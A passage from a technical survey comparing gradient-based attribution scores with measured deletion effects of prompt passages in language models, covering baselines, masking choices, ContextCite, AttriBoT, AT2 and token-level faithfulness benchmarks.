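Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 5). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −3), and multiplying each entry of that by the matching entry of (1, −1) gives (1, 3). The average of (3, 5) and (1, 3) is (2, 4), which is the diagonal. The interactions cancel out on average, but they make each estimate noisy, so strong interactions between passages require more random vectors. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers, which make the same method work for third and higher derivatives. One pass with one random vector, which they call a sketch, yields estimates of every order up to a chosen limit. The algorithm then deletes the passages with the most uncertain estimates and measures those effects directly.

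The accuracy guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which limits the combined size of all coefficients of order r, including the interactions, to α(B)/Bʳ for some function α. The proof uses B = 4, so the limit shrinks by a factor of four with each order. The number of runs stays independent of prompt length only if the limit does not grow with the number of passages.

A passage that dominates the model's attention can violate this assumption. Suppose that a passage has a share s of the attention in one layer. Their masking method reduces this share to s(1 − w)/(1 − sw) when the passage has weight w. Expanding this in powers of w gives

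s − (1 − s)(sw + s²w² + s³w³ + …)

Each coefficient is s times the one before, so the coefficients shrink by a factor of four or more only if s is at most 0.25. At w = 1, the first four orders account for 99.99% of the fall in attention if s = 0.1, but only 34% if s = 0.9. The expansion works well for passages that get little attention and badly for those that get nearly all of it. (A real model has many layers, so this is only a rough guide.)

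Their experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers ranked the twelve news items by slope and deleted the top one, which contained the answer, to measure its effect exactly. They then applied the sketches to the other eleven, with the answer still in the prompt. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. With eight sketches per trial, the new estimates also varied less than those from an earlier sketching method. But all eleven items were irrelevant to the question, so the experiment doesn't show that the expansion can predict the effect of a decisive passage.

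With the constants in the proof, the algorithm also saves no evaluations on ordinary prompts. An error of α(4)/16 with 99% confidence requires about 19,500 evaluations, and for any prompt with fewer passages than that, the algorithm just deletes each one. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, since the experiment used only eight sketches, but Liaw and colleagues call that experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting all twelve items may have been faster.

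## What stands for an absent passage

To measure how much an answer depends on a passage, an experimenter compares the real prompt with one that lacks the passage. Sarpong and Commey point out that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, stated or not. Common choices include a vector of zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. Deletion also involves a choice, since the experimenter can cut the passage out, hide it from the model but keep its place, or put other text there. As shown earlier, different choices can make a gradient score and a deletion effect disagree even for a linear model.

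### Baselines for gradient scores

The gradient norm has no baseline, since it only describes the model's behavior close to the real prompt. Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, because its score g · x is a first-order estimate of the effect of moving a token's embedding x to zero. For any other baseline x′, the estimate is g · (x − x′).

In the earlier example with gradient (3, −4) and embedding (0.2, 0.1), the token's score against a zero embedding was 0.2. If a padding token with the embedding (0.3, 0.1) stands for absence instead, the score is 3 × (−0.1) − 4 × 0 = −0.3. The gradient is the same, but the token now seems to make the response less likely.

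Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the real prompt, so its users have to pick a baseline. These are the usual candidates:

| Baseline | What replaces each token | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | normally no token has this embedding |
| Padding | the filler that evens out text lengths in a batch | the model may have learned nothing about it |
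| Mask | the blank that some models learn to fill in | most models that write from left to right don't have one |
| Average | the mean of all token embeddings | normally no token has this embedding either |
| Neutral text | real words on another subject | the new words have effects of their own |

### Why zero isn't blank

A model looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per token, and in training it receives only rows of that table. The zero vector normally isn't one of them, and neither is half the embedding of "1954". The model still computes a probability from these inputs, but nothing in its training taught it to treat them as missing text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, raise this objection to both zero embeddings and padding tokens in next-token prediction models. The zero vector might even have a meaning,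 because it could lie close to the embedding of a real word, as Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*.

Because of normalization, the first attention layer's input hardly changes along the path from zero, except in a tiny stretch next to zero that evenly spaced steps can miss. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves an extreme case: for layer normalization on its own, integrated gradients from zero with any fixed number of steps approaches zero as the small constant ε approaches zero.

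The slopes in that stretch can also be very steep, because halving a vector before normalization doubles the gradient. At 5% of the vector's full size, the gradient is 20 times as large. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that this scaling holds only roughly for a whole block of the network.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, plotted the slopes along such a path for a Llama model that was describing a person as "liberal". The plain gradient pointed to the word "Columbia" in the prompt. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their full size, the slopes were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, whatever those tokens were. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, models' tendency to direct a lot of attention to the first few positions. Further along the path, the highest slopes often belonged to function words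 such as "and". As a result, the integrated scores favoured early tokens and obscured "Columbia".

Part of this may be because they score tokens with the L2 norm, which prevents the cancellation that happens in a signed sum. Passage scores from signed sums may therefore be less affected.

### Paths that stay near real words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) tries to keep the path close to real words. The algorithm starts at the input word and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It then adjusts the anchor's entries so that each lies between the input word's value and that of the baseline, a padding token, and computes the gradient there. It repeats these steps from the adjusted anchor until the path reaches the baseline. The method still satisfies completeness.

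The new method was tested on three BERT-type models that classified film reviews. For DistilBERT on the short reviews in SST-2, it reduced the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. It did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Two years later, Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and the ranking reversed. The figures below, for DistilBERT on SST-2, show the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after removing the top-scoring 20% of words, so a larger fall is better.

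| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |

Gradient times input uses neither baseline, and its scores are identical in the two tests, which suggests that the tests are comparable. Ordinary integrated gradients improved far more with a baseline that appeared in the model's training than with a path near real words. With the mask baseline, it scored better than the discretized version on this measure in all nine combinations.

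Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, proposed another curved path near real words and reported better results than existing methods on almost all of their measures. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight path but averages the scores over many baselines along it. If the baselines are evenly spread, the slope at position α gets weight α, so the troublesome region near zero gets little weight. But the scores then add up to the output at the real prompt minus the average output along the path, which isn't the effect of removing anything.

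Madsen, Ismail and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens, so that its mask token came to represent "no information at this position". Integrated gradients can then start from masked input, which the model was trained to handle. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model that has no mask token.

### Blanking the whole prompt or one passage

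Choosing a blank leaves open how much of the prompt to blank. Let P be the passage, R the rest of the prompt, and P′ and R′ their blanked versions. If the baseline blanks everything, completeness gives

total score of P + total score of R = f(P, R) − f(P′, R′).

This fixes only the sum of the two totals. If the baseline blanks P but keeps R, every token in R has the same embedding at both ends of the path and scores zero. That leaves

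total score of P = f(P, R) − f(P′, R),

which is the effect of blanking that one passage.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose that in the earlier example ab, a is the passage and b is the question. A baseline that blanks the whole prompt understates the passage's effect, because it assigns half the credit to the question. Blanking only the passage gives the passage its full effect of 1. For a + b − ab, the whole-prompt baseline overstates the effect, assigning ½ to each input even though blanking either one alone changes nothing. A baseline that keeps the question but blanks all the passages can cause the same errors among the passages.

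Gradient times input with a zero baseline gives the same result in both designs because it uses only the slopes at the full prompt. The choice of design matters when a method follows a path. Even with the right design, the total equals the effect of blanking the passage, not deleting it. If twenty zero vectors replace the passage, the model still receives twenty inputs at those positions and may attend to them.

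Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients applies the single-item design to words. It moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed. On the measure in the table above, it scored 0.473 and beat ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations. Like deletion effects, its scores don't add up to the effect of masking everything at once. For BERT on SST-2, the gap was 4.82, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients.

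The method is slow because every word needs its own path. Scoring 2,000 long film reviews with BERT took about five days. One extra forward pass with the word masked gives the same total, so the method's good results are evidence for measuring removals directly.

Completeness also helps with a complaint from Pramanik and colleagues, who count it as a failure that integrated gradients gives every input feature a score of zero when the path lies entirely in a flat region. If the output never changes along the path, it is the same at the baseline and at the real input, so zero is the correct total for that comparison. The problem is the choice of a baseline that produces the same output as the input.

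Experiments sometimes mix the two designs. Ye and colleagues computed integrated gradients against a baseline of zeros for the whole prompt, but their erasure method removed one worked example and kept the rest. A disagreement between these scores could come from the difference between zeroing text and removing it, from how much of the prompt each method blanks out, or from interactions between the examples.

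### Cutting text out or hiding it

The deletion effect is usually measured by cutting the passage out of the prompt. If the passage has 20 tokens, every later token moves 20 places towards the start. Attention blocking leaves every token in its position and stops the other tokens from attending to the passage.

Liaw and colleagues block a token by dropping its terms from the attention softmax in every head of every layer. They show that the remaining tokens then have the same internal vectors as in a run without that token, as long as their positions stay fixed. Ye and colleagues use the same approach for erasure. The blocking has to apply to all later tokens. If it applies only to the response tokens, the passage's content can still reach them through tokens in between that attended to it.

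Given this equivalence, any difference between deletion and attention blocking comes from the shift in positions. The shift is probably harmless when the deleted passage is a short sentence. Deleting a long document could matter more, because it can bring distant evidence much closer to the question.

Both methods can break references. Suppose one sentence names the Harwick lighthouse and the next is "It closed in 1954". Removing the first sentence leaves "it" with nothing to refer to, which may make the answer less likely. The model did depend on the first sentence, but a reader could wrongly conclude that this sentence contains the date. Scoring the two sentences as one passage avoids this. A smaller problem is that removing document 3 from a numbered set either leaves a gap in the numbering or changes the labels of the documents after it.

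### Fillings that change the ranking

The choice of blank also affects tests of attribution methods. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues removed the top-scoring 5% to 20% of tokens from short stories and measured how far the log-probability of the last word fell. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, replacing the tokens with zeros gave an average fall of 1.56 for gradient times input and 0.69 for integrated gradients. When padding tokens were used instead, the same attribution scores gave falls of 0.80 and 0.81, so gradient times input no longer did better. On the Llama and Qwen models, changing the blank affected the order of these two methods much less.

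In *ICE* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infilling. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: sentiment in short reviews (SST-2), sentiment in long reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News), and whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens sampled from other examples. They call this replacement retrieval infill, although it inserts separate tokens rather than retrieved documents.

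Their measure is a win rate, the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that preserved the prediction less well than the chosen set. A score no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

| Model and task | Score | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
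| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Attention | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention did slightly better than the gradient when deletion was used, but with infill it did worse than random and 41 points worse than the gradient. On long reviews, infill mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text leaves so little of it.

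Such large changes were unusual. For attention, five of the 28 combinations of model and task crossed the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. In the short-text tasks, the median gap between deletion and infill was only 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the score.

Replacing removed text with padding tokens can work worse than deleting it. In a small test with GPT-2 on SST-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 13.4% with padding, while the gradient had 52.8% and 21.6%.

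### Unnatural prompts

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal object to tests that remove words or replace them with fixed values. A model trained on complete sentences may do badly on an incomplete one, whichever words are missing. The fall in probability then partly measures how unusual the input is. They prefer comparisons with inputs like those the model was trained on.

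This is a serious objection to the test in *ICE*, where "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive". Infill also produces unnatural text, turning the same phrase into "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty accept that any intervention produces inputs unlike the training data.

The objection is much weaker for whole passages. A search assistant that usually supplies five documents could easily have found four, so removing one leaves a prompt that the assistant might have built itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues count a removal as valid only if training has prepared the model for the resulting input. Ordinary language models are far better prepared for a shorter list of documents than for a row of zero vectors. Removing one sentence from a paragraph is harder to justify, and removing one step from an argument is harder still, because the remaining text may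 no longer make sense.

Deleting irrelevant passages also checks whether deletion itself disturbs the model. If it did, removing any passage would lower the probability of the response. In the lighthouse example, removing the passages about herring and the ferry changes the log-probability by 0.01 or less, so the fall of 3.68 for passage 2 can't be a general effect of shortening the prompt. The check doesn't detect damage specific to one passage, such as a broken reference.

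Replacing the passage with another real passage keeps the prompt's length, but makes the score depend on the replacement. Suppose that replacing passage 2 with an unrelated note about the weather lowers the probability of the reply from 0.80 to 0.02, just as deletion does. A passage about a different lighthouse that closed in 1962 might lower it to 0.003, because it contains a wrong date. The effect would then be 5.59 instead of 3.68, and the extra 1.9 would come from the new passage. Averaging over many replacements reduces this problem, but each one requires another forward pass.

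## Experiments that compare gradient scores with measured deletion effects

Saturation, interactions and the choice of baseline can all make gradient scores differ from deletion effects, but only experiments can show how much they differ in practice. Two studies from 2024 summed gradients over whole passages and then removed passages from real prompts. In both, gradients were worse at finding the influential passages than methods based on removals. Newer studies use smaller units, such as single tokens, and their results are more mixed.

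### Gradients against ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared gradient scores with their own method, ContextCite. They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The models summarized news stories and answered questions about web pages, Wikipedia articles or sets of short documents, with up to 1,000 examples per dataset. Each passage was one sentence. The average prompt had 32 sentences for news stories and 166 for TyDi QA, a dataset of questions about whole Wikipedia articles. The researchers scored each sentence of the response separately and averaged the results.

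ContextCite makes several copies of the prompt and removes random passages from each, giving every passage an even chance of staying. It runs the model on each copy and records the log-odds of the original response. It then fits a linear formula that predicts these log-odds from which passages are present, and each passage's weight is its score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so a few runs can be enough. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with 32 runs, while deleting them one at a time would have taken 99.

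Leaving aside LASSO's shrinkage, each of these weights is the average effect of removing a passage from prompts where every other passage has an even chance of being present, whereas a deletion effect is measured on the full prompt. In the function a + b − ab, either input is enough by itself. Removing a lowers the output by 1 if b is absent and by 0 if b is present, so the weight is ½, while the deletion effect is 0. For ab, which needs both inputs, the weight is again ½, but the deletion effect is 1. For xyz at (2, 3, 4), removing x changes the output only in the quarter of prompts that contain both y and z. Each input therefore has a weight of 24/4 = 6, a deletion effect of 24 and an integrated gradient of 8.

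With only 32 runs, ContextCite beat the gradient norm on every model and dataset, on both the top-k log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Cohen-Wang and colleagues chart these results without giving the values, so it is less clear how large the advantage is.

ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it is fitted to the same kind of random removals that the LDS uses as its test. Gradients are at a disadvantage because they describe how the model behaves near the full prompt, while the LDS tests them on prompts that lack about half of their passages. The gradient norm is further limited because it is never negative, so it predicts that every removal will make the response less likely.

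The top-k drop is a fairer test, especially at k = 1, where a method only has to pick the passage with the largest deletion effect. The gradient norm performed worse there too, so removing many passages together can't fully explain its poor result.

Gradient times input did worse than the gradient norm. This is surprising, because gradient times input is a first-order estimate of a deletion effect and the norm isn't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't explain the result, but two problems from earlier sections probably contribute. Normalization layers hide much of the effect of shrinking an embedding, which is the change that gradient times input measures. Positive and negative token scores can also cancel when summed over a sentence. The norm covers changes in every direction, and its token scores can't cancel because they are never negative. Its bias towards long passages also did less harm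 here, because every passage was a single sentence.

The HotpotQA test may have underestimated some deletion effects. Each document in this dataset has a title, and the researchers kept the title in the prompt as long as at least one of the document's sentences remained. Deleting a single sentence therefore left the title, which can contain the name that the question asks for.

ContextCite needs more computation than a gradient, but not enormously more. Its 32 prompts contain half the passages on average, so they take about as much arithmetic as 16 full prompts. For a three-sentence response, the gradient needs three backward passes and takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes. ContextCite can use the same 32 runs for all three sentences, so it takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as the gradient in this case.

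### Finding the passages with the largest deletion effects

Liu and colleagues compared gradient norms with exact deletion effects in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). They took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and deleted each passage in turn.

| Dataset | Text in the prompt | Passage | Average number of passages | Average tokens per prompt |
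|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles | sentence | 41 | 1,249 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | up to ten paragraphs of one Wikipedia article | sentence | 50 | 1,592 |
| QASPER | a research paper on language processing | paragraph | 38 | 4,116 |

Liu and colleagues then scored each method by its mean average precision (mAP) at finding the outliers, the passages with unusually large effects. They compared their own method, AttriBoT, with the gradient norm, attention weights, ContextCite, and a simple measure of each passage's similarity to the response. AttriBoT estimates deletion effects with less computation, and its many versions trade accuracy for speed.

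Liu and colleagues plotted mAP against computing time. With the Llama model, AttriBoT gave the best trade-off on all three datasets, from its slowest versions to its fastest. Some version of AttriBoT therefore found the important passages at least as well as the gradient norm without taking longer. With the Qwen model, attention weights did about ten points better than they had with Llama and were competitive with AttriBoT, but the gradient norm was not. As with ContextCite, the plots have no printed values, so they don't give an exact mAP for gradients.

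Gradient norms fell behind on both HotpotQA and QASPER. HotpotQA's sentences average about 30 tokens and QASPER's passages about 108, so the problem isn't confined to short passages.

mAP depends only on the ranks of the outliers. It doesn't show whether an important sentence's gradient norm ranked just too low or near the bottom, and it doesn't test the order of the remaining passages. It is a reasonable measure for a user who wants to see the two or three sentences behind an answer, but it gives much less evidence about whether gradients could predict how far the answer's probability would fall.

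### Shortcuts for deletion

AttriBoT also weakens the main argument for gradients, which is their low cost. It combines the reuse of earlier calculations with three other shortcuts:

- **Deleting in two stages.** The method first deletes whole paragraphs and keeps those with the largest effects. It builds a shorter prompt from these paragraphs and deletes their sentences one at a time.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the deletion effects for the large model's response. It doesn't have to write the response, only to assign it a probability.
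- **Filtering with a smaller model.** The small model picks out the most promising passages, and the large model measures their effects in a prompt that contains only those passages.

The table assumes a prompt with 40 sentences in ten paragraphs of four. It uses Liu and colleagues' approximation that the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and its unit is one forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model over the full prompt. The deletion rows use Liu and colleagues' formulas, which don't count the passes with nothing deleted.

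| Method | Forward passes of the large model |
|---|---|
| Exact deletion | 39 |
| Exact deletion, reusing calculations | 19.5 |
| Two stages, keeping two paragraphs | 10.4 |
| Filtering with an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping ten sentences | 6.7 |
| Deletion in the 8-billion-parameter model | 4.5 |
| Deletion in a 1-billion-parameter model | 0.6 |
| Gradient in the large model | about 2 |

Testing one deletion in the smallest model takes about a seventieth of the arithmetic of a pass through the large model, so the smallest model can test about 140 passages with the arithmetic the large model needs for one gradient. Reusing calculations would roughly double that number.

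The shortcuts are useful only if they preserve the deletion effects. On HotpotQA, effects from the 70-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from the 1-billion-parameter model. When Liu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model as a filter and kept its ten highest-scoring sentences, they retained 85% of the large model's outliers.

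The two-stage method relies on another assumption, that a paragraph with an influential sentence will itself have a large deletion effect. To check this, Liu and colleagues added up the deletion effects of each paragraph's sentences and found that the sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph.

This result suggests that summing accurate sentence scores introduces little error on this dataset, so the gradient norm's errors probably arise earlier, within sentences or in the gradients themselves.

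A correlation of 0.97 is possible even if all the sums are too large by the same factor, and a few paragraphs with very large effects can dominate the correlation when most effects are near zero. HotpotQA questions also tend to combine facts from different articles, so the strongest interactions are likely to be between paragraphs, where this comparison can't detect them. The correlation might be lower for a contract whose clauses refer to each other.

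Together, AttriBoT's shortcuts made deletion more than 300 times as fast. Scoring the passages then took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write its response, and the scores still matched the exact deletion effects more closely than those of the earlier methods. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences that support each answer, the 300-fold speedup lowered the mAP against these labels by only 10%.

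Deletion effects measured in a smaller model can still be misleading about a larger one. If the large model learned a fact in training and the small model didn't, deleting the passage that states the fact could have a large effect in the small model and almost none in the large one. Models from different families may differ in more ways, and Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT became somewhat less accurate when a Mistral or Qwen model replaced the smaller Llama model. A gradient computed in the large model at least reflects the model that wrote the response.

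One could also compute gradients in the small model, which would take only about 0.03 large-model passes. This would reduce compute relative to deletion by the same proportion as before, but the absolute reduction would be small unless the prompt had hundreds of passages. The longest TyDi QA article in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, had 872 sentences. Gradients also remain attractive when no smaller related model is available. For a typical question with a few dozen passages, though, compute is no longer a strong reason to prefer them.

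### Learning from removals in advance

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, another method that avoids repeated deletions. AT2 learns once, from a set of deletions, how to use attention weights to predict a deletion's effect. The model already computes these weights when it generates a response, so explaining that response requires no backward pass or new deletions.

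A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Simply averaging over the heads had worked well in ContextCite's tests with Llama but badly with Phi. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ instead:

passage score = Σ θₕ × (attention from the response to the passage in head h), summed over all heads h

The attention term adds up the weights on the passage's tokens and averages this sum over the response's tokens. To find the coefficients θ, the researchers remove random sets of passages from training examples, measure how the response's probability changes, and choose the values that best predict those changes.

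Suppose one head places 0.5 of its attention on passage 2 and 0.1 on passage 4, while another does the reverse. Averaging the two heads gives both passages the same score, 0.3. If the removals show that only the first head's attention predicts the model's behaviour, its coefficient might be 2 and the other's 0. The scores would then be 1.0 for passage 2 and 0.2 for passage 4.

In tests on prompts and on models' own intermediate reasoning, AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many removals for every example, and was several times more efficient. Its main drawback is that it must be trained separately for each model to learn that model's coefficients. Still, the method shows that internal quantities other than gradients can estimate removal effects with little compute, as long as someone calibrates them against real removals. Summed gradients have no such calibration step. Their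 formula fixes how much each gradient counts, whether or not the sum matches the effect of removing the passage.

### Results for single words

Most newer comparisons with gradients score tokens or words, and these results may not carry over to passages. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words in DROP, a dataset of questions that require simple calculations from a text, it still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many different words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. If so, a linear formula, or any sum of separate scores, would fit less well.

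*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares token scores in current language models. One test removes the highest-scoring tokens first, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's answer changes. The figures below are areas under the resulting curve for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and higher is better. IMDb contains long film reviews, SST2 contains short ones, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. Integrated gradients used 16 steps.

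| Score | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |

On film reviews, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random numbers, and gradient times input did only slightly better than random numbers. On BoolQ, all three clearly beat both random numbers and the two methods that did best on film reviews. Results were similar for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, except that attention did almost as well as the gradient scores on BoolQ.

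The BoolQ result is encouraging for gradients because BoolQ is the closest of these tasks to answering from a prompt with passages. The companion test, which starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring tokens first, supports this result. A lower area is better in this test, and the three gradient scores had areas of 0.10 to 0.11 on BoolQ with Llama, compared with 0.19 for attention and Value Zeroing and 0.21 for random numbers. On IMDb, the gradient scores also beat random numbers in this test, but attention did much better.

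The BoolQ figures also show that a measured effect isn't always the best predictor of the effect of a larger removal. Value Zeroing measures the effect of suppressing each token, yet it did worse on BoolQ than gradients did. In earlier work on film reviews, You and colleagues similarly found that the effects of deleting single tokens poorly predicted the effect of removing whole chunks. Neither result contradicts the comparisons with whole passages, because ContextCite and AttriBoT both remove the units they score.

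### When the test depends on the size of the scores

The same 2026 study found a serious flaw in soft perturbation, a popular alternative to deleting tokens. This test randomly sets token embeddings to zero, using each token's score as its probability of being kept. If the scores are faithful, the model's output should stay close to the original. But a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, which improves its result on the test even if the scores are inaccurate.

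On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The resulting faithfulness values were 0.132 for random scores and 0.089 for integrated gradients, where higher is supposed to mean more faithful. A reader who saw only these two values would conclude that random scores explain the model better.

The researchers correct for this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text on average. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, so the test keeps an average of 0.9 tokens. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to 1.2 tokens without changing their order. The researchers repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% to get a curve for each method, then compare the areas under the curves.

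These are the corrected results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over five datasets. The first test keeps the high-scoring tokens, and the second removes them. Higher numbers are better in both columns. In the second, they mean that removing the tokens changed the model's output more.

| Score | Keeping high-scoring tokens | Removing high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.510 | 0.377 |
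| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

All the methods beat random numbers at finding tokens that help to preserve the output. The second column, which resembles deletion, measures how well they find tokens whose removal changes the output. In that column, gradient times input and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random numbers, and the plain gradient did barely better. Grad-ELLM, which the same study introduces, combines gradients with attention and narrowly beat attention in that column.

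The weak results for removal may come partly from the test. Scattered zero vectors may change a model's output sharply wherever they are placed, which would make it harder to tell a good score from a random one.

### Explaining why a model wrote the wrong token

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, to mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then attributed the difference between the two logits to the tokens of the prompt. The prompts ranged from instructions averaging 54 tokens to records of software agents at work averaging more than 12,000.

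A contrastive score needs a suitable alternative token, and most of the failures that Tan and colleagues studied lacked one. They required that swapping in the alternative put the model back on course to a correct answer. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. About 196 of the 926 failures, or roughly one in five, met these conditions. The share was highest for mathematics problems, at 41%, and lowest for the agent tasks, at 17%.

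They conclude that the scores give useful clues about some failures but not all. Their main analysis examines whether the scores help explain a mistake, not whether they predict the effect of a deletion, and it covers only mistakes that depend on one identifiable token. Measuring an ordinary deletion effect doesn't require a correct alternative for comparison, so an experimenter could do it for all 926 responses. This would show which passages made the wrong response more likely, but not why the model gave it instead of a particular correct one.

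### Integrated gradients and learned edits

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) has the clearest recent comparison of integrated gradients with removal, although it doesn't remove any text. In it, Im, Oldfield and colleagues studied how a hint in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. They gave a small Gemma 4 model and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model descriptions of moral disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included a remark from the user that the writer probably was.

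The researchers trained a small network to imitate the effect of adding or removing this remark. The network edits the model's internal vector at each token, halfway through the layers, to bring the model's predictions closer to those for the other version of the prompt. For the DeepSeek model, the edits closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of predictions.

Im and colleagues then used integrated gradients to divide this improvement among the individual edits. They averaged slopes over 16 steps from no edits to the full edits. To check the scores, they set one edit to zero, left the others in place, and measured how far the predictions moved away from the target.

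This setup avoids the difficulty of choosing a baseline, because integrated gradients and the removal test both represent the absence of an edit as an edit of zero, which is the original model. Any disagreement between the two methods must therefore have other causes, such as interactions between edits or too few integration steps.

For each response, the researchers took the five edits with the largest absolute scores and five others at random. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores of these ten edits and the effects of removing them. The table gives the median over responses. RelP, a method related to relevance propagation, uses gradients only at the starting point, where there are no edits.

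| Score | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The advantage over RelP fits the earlier finding that averaging gradients along a path helps when the output is far from linear. But RelP also changes how gradients pass through several parts of the model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

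The choice of edits makes the correlations higher than they would be for a typical set. If the five largest scores are all positive, a method that correctly places those five edits above the five random ones, but orders the edits within each group no better than chance, would still have an average rank correlation of 0.76. Medians of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore possible even if integrated gradients separates large effects from ordinary ones but gives little information about their order within each group.

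The correlations were lower when Im and colleagues included every edit, using ten responses for each model. They suspect that noise determines the order of most edits because their scores are so small. This noise would matter less to a user who only wants the most influential passages, but it would be a problem for anyone ranking all of them.

The comparison with edit size suggests controlling for passage length in experiments on prompts. Larger edits tend to have larger effects, and edit size alone gave a correlation of 0.53 for the DeepSeek model. Longer passages may also have larger deletion effects, and summed gradient norms grow with length, so some of the agreement between gradient scores and deletion effects could come from length alone. Neither ContextCite nor AttriBoT lists passage length among the baselines in its evaluation.

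Those two evaluations also leave out integrated gradients, so they don't show how well integrated gradients summed over retrieved passages would match the effects of deleting them. The nearest results for prompt text use averages over sentences, and they conflict. Integrated gradients did best overall in Xu and Durrett's tests but worse than direct sentence perturbation in Walker and Ewetz's. A direct test would keep the question fixed, blank all the retrieved passages in the baseline, and compare each passage's summed score with its deletion effect. It would also need to report how well passage length predicts the deletion effects by itself.

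## Tests in which the decisive passage is known in advance

Comparing gradient scores with the measured effects of deleting passages treats deletion as correct, so it can't reveal cases where deletion itself picks the wrong passage. Some researchers instead write a prompt in which only one passage contains what the model needs, so they know which passage is decisive without measuring it. They check that the model answers correctly, then see whether a method gives that passage the highest score.

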